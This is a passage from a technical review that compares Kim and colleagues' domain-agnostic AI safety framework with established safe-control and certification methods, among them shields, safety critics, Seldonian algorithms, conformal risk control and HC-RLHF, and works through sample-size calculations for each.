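These constraints force $y$ to equal $u$ when $z$ is 1 and to equal 0 when $z$ is 0. A critic with 100 such units therefore becomes a mixed-integer program with 100 on/off variables.

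The warehouse then never ships more than it has, even if the critic's estimates are badly wrong. The same holds for any other limit the planner can write as a linear formula, such as truck capacity. It does not hold for a limit on empty shelves, which depends on tomorrow's unknown demand. The solver also tends to pick quantities whose profit the critic overestimates, much as it finds plans for which a learned constraint is too lenient.

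This arrangement loses much of the policy's speed, since every decision again requires solving a mixed-integer program. But the program's size depends mainly on the critic rather than the number of days planned ahead, because the critic's estimate already includes future profit.

*Learning to control inexact Benders decomposition via reinforcement learning* (2025) limits the learned policy to controlling the solution procedure and leaves the production quantities to the solver. The procedure, Benders decomposition, splits a very large optimization problem into two parts and solves them in turn. In a factory, the first part could choose which lines to run, and the second could find the best quantities for that choice. Solving the second part produces new constraints that steer the first towards better choices. A bad decision by the policy should mostly waste computing time, as long as the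 solver still checks the finished plan against every plant limit.

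## How does the domain-agnostic framework relate to the established methods?

Kim and colleagues designed their domain-agnostic framework to add a safety check to any AI model, and tested it in reinforcement learning, text generation and production planning. Most of its parts have counterparts in older methods. For each decision, Kim and colleagues take candidate actions from an AI model and use a safety classifier to predict which are unsafe. They use internal test data, which are examples with known safety labels, to estimate how often a prediction of "safe" is wrong. In this step, known as conservative testing, they count the errors with a margin so that the estimated risk is an upper bound. An optimisation step then picks the best candidate whose estimated risk is within the user's threshold. If no candidate passes, the system takes a default action.

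### Blocking actions without a model

In Kim and colleagues' Safety Gym experiment, the framework divides the robot's continuous actions into discrete candidates, removes the unsafe ones and samples from the rest, much as a policy chooses from the list of actions a preemptive shield provides. It relies on a classifier and on 5 million safe and 5 million unsafe examples from simulation, rather than on a model of the environment.

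The two methods also define an unsafe action differently. A deterministic shield blocks an action if even perfect behaviour afterwards might not prevent a violation. Kim and colleagues call an action unsafe if the robot enters a hazard zone within the next 60 actions, which depends on how the robot continues. They collected their examples with pretrained policies, so harmless actions could look unsafe if the policy was clumsy, and risky ones safe if it was skilful. If later training changes the policy, the old labels may no longer match its behaviour.

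A probabilistic shield calculates a separate risk for each state and action, whereas the framework estimates the average risk over all actions the classifier predicts to be safe. Suppose the classifier passes a million actions and 100 of them are unsafe, a rate of 0.0001. If all 100 occurred in a narrow gap between two hazards, and the robot entered that gap 1,000 times, the risk there would be 10%, but the average would still meet a threshold of 0.0001.

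*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) similarly contrasts formal verifiers with classifiers. Within its domain, a verifier gives an exact guarantee, while a classifier gives only an approximate one. Both need a new check when the domain changes.

Kim and colleagues also argue that projecting actions onto a safe set gives suboptimal results and cannot guarantee constraints that depend on an unknown state. The first point is fair, since the nearest permitted production plan can earn less than another permitted plan. The second applies to plain projection, but not to safety filters that allow for uncertainty, such as those of Zhao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

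### Fixed prices and a planner's program

Kim and colleagues train the classifier through the optimisation step by extending Vlastelica and colleagues' method for differentiating through a solver. During training, they replace each constraint with a penalty of β per unit of violation. Unlike PPO-Lag's multiplier, β stays fixed.

A fixed penalty β per unit of violation is less of a problem in the framework than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where it cannot reliably produce a chosen number of overloads. Each candidate in the framework either passes or fails the risk check, so β only has to be large enough to make the program reject those that fail. If an overload earns the factory an extra $300 and counts as one unit of violation, any β above $300 is enough. When the system is in use, the optimisation step enforces the constraint directly, so a badly chosen β can affect only what the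 classifier and the policy have learned.

The optimisation step is a production planner's chance-constrained program. If $s_k$ are the possible states, $p_k$ their estimated probabilities given the classifier's output, and $r$ the user's threshold, an action $u$ must satisfy

$$c(u,s_k)+Mq_k\ge 0\ \text{ for every } k,\qquad \sum_k p_kq_k\le r,\qquad q_k\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $q_k$ to 1 switches the constraint off in state $k$, as in a planner's big-M program. The framework weights each state by its probability, whereas a planner's sampled scenarios all count equally. If the classifier's output implies a 3% chance of low demand, 27% of normal demand and 70% of high demand, then with a 5% threshold the program can switch the constraint off only for low demand. In Safety Gym, the framework uses only two states, safe and unsafe, so the program reduces to comparing one number with the threshold.

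Each constraint has its own threshold, so a factory that wants to limit the joint risk has to split it among the constraints, as planners do.

The framework can also take its candidates from a PPO-Lag policy, so the two methods are complementary. Wrapped around PPO-Lag, it had 3 collisions in 10 million actions at its strictest settings, while PPO-Lag alone had 1,000 to 3,000 at similar reward. Some of this gap is expected because nothing checks PPO-Lag's actions after training. Comparing the framework with another learned filter around the same policy would be a fairer test of its contribution.

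### Safety critics

The framework's nearest relative in reinforcement learning is the safety critic, a network that estimates the risk that an action will eventually lead to failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Be Safe*, train theirs to satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s')+(1-f(s'))\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')\bigr],$$

where $f(s')$ is 1 if the next state is a failure and 0 otherwise, $a'$ is the policy's next action and γ is a discount factor. They first train the critic where failures are acceptable, for example in a simulator. When the agent then learns a new task, it chooses only among actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a robotic hand, they report considerably fewer failures than with earlier methods.

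Discounting makes distant failures count for less. With γ at 0.9, a guaranteed failure 30 steps ahead has a value of about 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 allows it. Kim and colleagues' labels give full weight to any collision within 60 actions and none to later ones.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their framework resembles established methods. In their ablations, which are experiments with parts of the framework removed, they trained the classifier with a standard loss and without conservative testing, and in Safety Gym they also left the policy unchanged. They write that the result is essentially rejection sampling, and cite Srinivasan and colleagues as an example. The full framework did better in Safety Gym, but it is unclear which part helped because the ablations removed several at once. In text generation, the full framework beat the ablation that used LoRA, a technique that trains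 only a small set of added weights, but was only competitive with the one without LoRA. The ablations are not quite safety critics, because a safety critic also learns from its own estimates for later states.

The framework adds a measurement of the classifier's errors, which an ordinary critic lacks. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) had already combined a learned safety predictor with such a measurement. In its experiment, a simulated robot moved through furnished rooms using camera images, and a network trained on 500 runs predicted whether the robot could still recover. Additional runs were used to calibrate the predictions. The robot reached the desired safety rate with calibration, but not with a naive version that used the network's own confidence without adjustment.

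### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(g(\mathrm{alg}(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $D$ is the data, $\mathrm{alg}(D)$ is the model or policy the algorithm returns, and $g$ is positive if that result is unsafe. The user defines $g$ and the permitted probability δ of receiving an unsafe result. A common design works as follows:

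1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate on the first part.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on $g$ that holds with probability $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

The split matters because training picks a candidate that does well on the first part, so its results there are too favourable. Kim and colleagues use their internal test data for both training and testing, and compensate with the margin in conservative testing. The margin their theory requires depends on how densely the data cover the possible inputs, and they admit that the margin used in practice may be smaller.

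The two guarantees also refer to different probabilities. The framework limits the chance that a decision violates a constraint, while a Seldonian algorithm uses δ to limit the chance that the whole procedure returns an unsafe policy. A factory can have both by defining $g$ as its overload rate minus 0.0001 and setting δ to 5%. If 100 factories followed this procedure, on average at most five would receive a policy with an overload rate above 0.0001.

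Thomas and colleagues argue that chance-constrained programs are practical only if the user knows the distribution of the uncertain quantities. Planners can avoid this requirement by sampling scenarios, but the usual bounds then hold only if the problem is convex. A test on separate data works for any model, including a large neural network.

### How much data a separate test needs

If a policy's violation rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no violation in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0001, the factory needs

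$$(1-0.0001)^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 30{,}000,$$

and every trial must be free of violations. With one violation, it would need about 47,000 trials, and with three, about 78,000. A policy also has to be much safer than the threshold to pass reliably. If its true rate is 0.00005, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a violation.

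The number of trials needed in a separate test does not depend on how many inputs the policy reads. For their framework, Kim and colleagues give a scaling law that depends heavily on the number of inputs. The law bounds the expected number of internal test examples by $A\alpha^{-2n_y}$, where α limits both kinds of classifier error (passing unsafe actions and rejecting safe ones), $A$ is a constant and $n_y$ is the number of input dimensions. With ten inputs, halving α multiplies the bound by about a million, while halving the rate checked by a separate test only doubles the number of trials. However, the scaling law also covers finding a good classifier, while a separate test can only accept or reject an existing one.

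The factory can test 20 candidates on the same data with only twice as many trials as it needs for one, 60,000 instead of 30,000. By Boole's inequality, it still has 95% confidence if it limits each candidate's chance of wrongly passing to 0.25%.

The trials must be independent and resemble actual use. Kim and colleagues' 10 million labelled examples don't qualify, because half are unsafe by design and many come from the same episodes. Their final evaluation of 10,000 episodes, each with 1,000 actions, is closer. A result of 3 collisions shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.08% of episodes contain one. This calculation assumes nothing about the classifier, but it does assume that the episodes are independent and the setting was chosen in advance. Kim and colleagues evaluated several settings, and if there were 20, the bound would rise to about 0.12%.

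The framework also uses a prior, which is the user's own estimate of how likely each safety-related state is, and this can reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the user knows that 1% of proposed actions are unsafe, and the classifier passes 90% of the safe ones. To keep unsafe actions below 0.01% of those it passes, the classifier may miss at most about 0.9% of unsafe actions. Testing it on about 340 fresh unsafe examples without a miss is enough to show that it meets this limit. But if 10% of proposed actions are actually unsafe, the same classifier could pass unsafe actions at 11 times the permitted rate. Internal test data would not reveal the mistake, because the user supplies the prior.

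### A Seldonian test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a separate safety test to *Safe RLHF*. Its method, HC-RLHF, first trains a language model under a limit on average cost, as *Safe RLHF* does. The test then takes new prompts, scores the language model's answers with the learned cost model and calculates

$$\bar z+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,m-1},$$

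where $\bar z$ is the average cost of $m$ answers minus the permitted cost, σ is the standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the result is above zero, the method returns no model. With 4,000 answers, a standard deviation of 10 and δ at 10%, the average would have to be at least 0.2 below the limit. During training, the method aims for more than twice this margin, so that the candidate is likely to pass.

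In one experiment, the researchers ran the method 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 training examples per run and a permitted failure probability of 10%. All 30 candidates passed the test and were safe on a large separate dataset. If the runs count as independent, this result shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. But since every candidate was safe, the experiment provides no evidence that the test catches unsafe ones.

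In another experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 72,000 examples and set aside 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF met all five limits they tried, from 0 down to −12. *Safe RLHF* met the first three but not −9 or −12. They ran each setting only once, so *Safe RLHF* might do better or worse in another run.

HC-RLHF's model was safer than *Safe RLHF*'s without being less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged the answer more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

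The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, which HC-RLHF trains only to predict which of two answers people consider more harmful. Adding 5 to every score would leave all these predictions unchanged, so an average below zero doesn't by itself mean that the answers are harmless. *Safe RLHF* trains its cost model with extra terms that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these out. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test data, an assumption that fails when someone tries to provoke harmful answers. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) addresses the problem with averages by fine-tuning language models under chance constraints.

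### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction from prediction errors to other kinds of loss. The user has a setting that makes the system stricter, such as the cutoff above which a classifier rejects an answer. The method selects the least strict setting that meets a condition on $n$ labelled examples. For losses of 0 or 1, with $k$ failures, the condition is

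$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. If α is 5% and there are 1,000 examples, the system may fail on at most 49 of them. If α is 0.01%, the system needs 9,999 examples without a failure.

This is a third of the 30,000 trials in the earlier calculation, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the labelled datasets the user might have collected, so an unrepresentative dataset can still lead to a system with a higher risk. A user who wants 95% confidence in one system needs the 30,000 trials.

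The method has two requirements. The labelled and new examples must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a stricter setting must never increase the loss. These requirements suit a filter for single answers from a language model. In reinforcement learning, blocking an action changes which states the agent visits next, so a stricter setting may lead it into unfamiliar and more dangerous ones. Treating each full episode as one example helps with exchangeability, but a stricter setting could still increase the loss.

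### A Bayesian bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues look for a limit on the risk of each action in its context, which could be stricter in a dangerous situation than in a harmless one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) assigns a prior probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The true theory generated the data, so its probability tends to rise.

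The argument also works for data that are not independent, such as data an agent collects through its own actions. If the true theory has a prior probability of w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its updated probability never falls below δw. A cautious agent can therefore consider every theory with a probability of at least δw and use the highest risk that any of them predicts. If w is 1% and δ is 5%, this includes every theory with a probability of at least 0.05%. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.1% and predicts a 40% risk of harm, while all the others predict almost none. The bound is then 40%, and the agent would probably not take the action.

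The agent needs no formula for the dynamics, but the true theory has to be on its list and someone has to assume a minimum for $w$. The calculation may also be infeasible with enough theories to describe a real plant. The framework's prior is much simpler, since it covers only the probability of each safety-related state. But Bengio and colleagues' approach can include uncertainty about what the safety rule means, while the framework takes the meaning as given.

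### Certifying a policy from its runs

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) certifies a trained policy by sampling its runs, without a model of the environment. "Probably approximately safe" means that, with a chosen confidence, the violation rate stays below a chosen level. The method labels whole runs rather than single states, so it can include rules that no single state can violate, such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed.

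Prashant and Easwaran use these runs to construct two boundaries around states where the policy behaves safely, a strict one for a low violation rate and a looser one for a higher rate. States between the two are tentatively unsafe. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses states and can generate new ones, produces more states from this region, and the policy trains on them. They report that this narrows the gap between the boundaries much more effectively than adding random disturbances or random actions.

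One established method certifies and improves a policy but does not check its actions during deployment, so the framework could supplement it. The method assumes that every initial state is safe and that runs during deployment resemble the sampled ones. Additional training changes the policy, which then needs a new certificate.

### What each method needs and how it can fail

| Method | What it must know | When it acts | What it guarantees | How it fails |
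|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods | Costs measured in training runs | Training | Nothing for the final policy in practice; aims at an average cost | Rare disasters, changed conditions |
| Shields | A model of the dangers | Before each action | No violations, or a limited risk, if the model is correct | Wrong model or state estimate |
| Safety filters | The effect of actions on the constraint | Before each action | The system stays in a safe set, if the model is correct | Wrong model, no permitted action |
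| Chance-constrained programs | The distribution or independent samples | Each plan | A limited probability of violation | Changed distribution, learned constraints that are too lenient |
| Safety critics | Examples of failures | Before each action | Nothing without calibration | Underestimated risks in unfamiliar states |
| Seldonian algorithms | Separate test data | Before release | An unsafe result with probability at most δ | No solution, changed conditions |
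| Conformal risk control | Exchangeable labelled data | Before release | A limited expected loss | Decisions that change later inputs |
| Bayesian harm bound | A list of theories that includes the true one | Before each action | An upper bound on the risk in context | Missing theory, excessive caution |
| Probably approximately safe policies | Representative runs, safe initial states | After training | Bounds on the violation rate | Unrepresentative runs |
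| Domain-agnostic framework | Labelled data, a prior, a safe default action | Before each action | A limited probability of violation per action, if the prior is correct and the error margin is large enough | Wrong prior, poor coverage, unsafe default |

### Is it the first domain-agnostic framework?

Kim and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to propose a domain-agnostic AI safety framework and validate it in several domains. By "domain-agnostic" they mean it works with any AI model from any domain. They define safety as meeting the user's constraints at the probability thresholds the user sets.

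Seldonian algorithms are older and largely fit this description. The user sets the constraint and the permitted probability of failure, and the definition applies to any algorithm that learns from data. In 2017, Thomas and colleagues used the approach to prevent sexist predictions and harmful insulin treatments, and HC-RLHF later applied it to language models. Kim and colleagues cite none of this work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) also came before their work. It makes a general proposal for quantitative guarantees that combines a safety specification, a world model and a verifier, though its contribution is mainly conceptual.

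Kim and colleagues' framework has real advantages over Seldonian algorithms. A Seldonian algorithm usually decides once whether to release a model, and may return nothing. The framework checks every action, always returns one because it has a default, and lets the user change the threshold without retraining. Combining these features with a trainable chance-constrained program and testing them in three domains may well be new, but that is narrower than claiming to be the first domain-agnostic framework.

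The framework also takes considerable work to adapt to each domain. For the robot, Kim and colleagues chose a 60-action horizon and a default action of slowing down or stopping. For the language model, they used an existing cost model to label answers and wrote an apology as the default. In a new domain, someone has to make these choices again and supply a prior, and the guarantee depends on getting them right.
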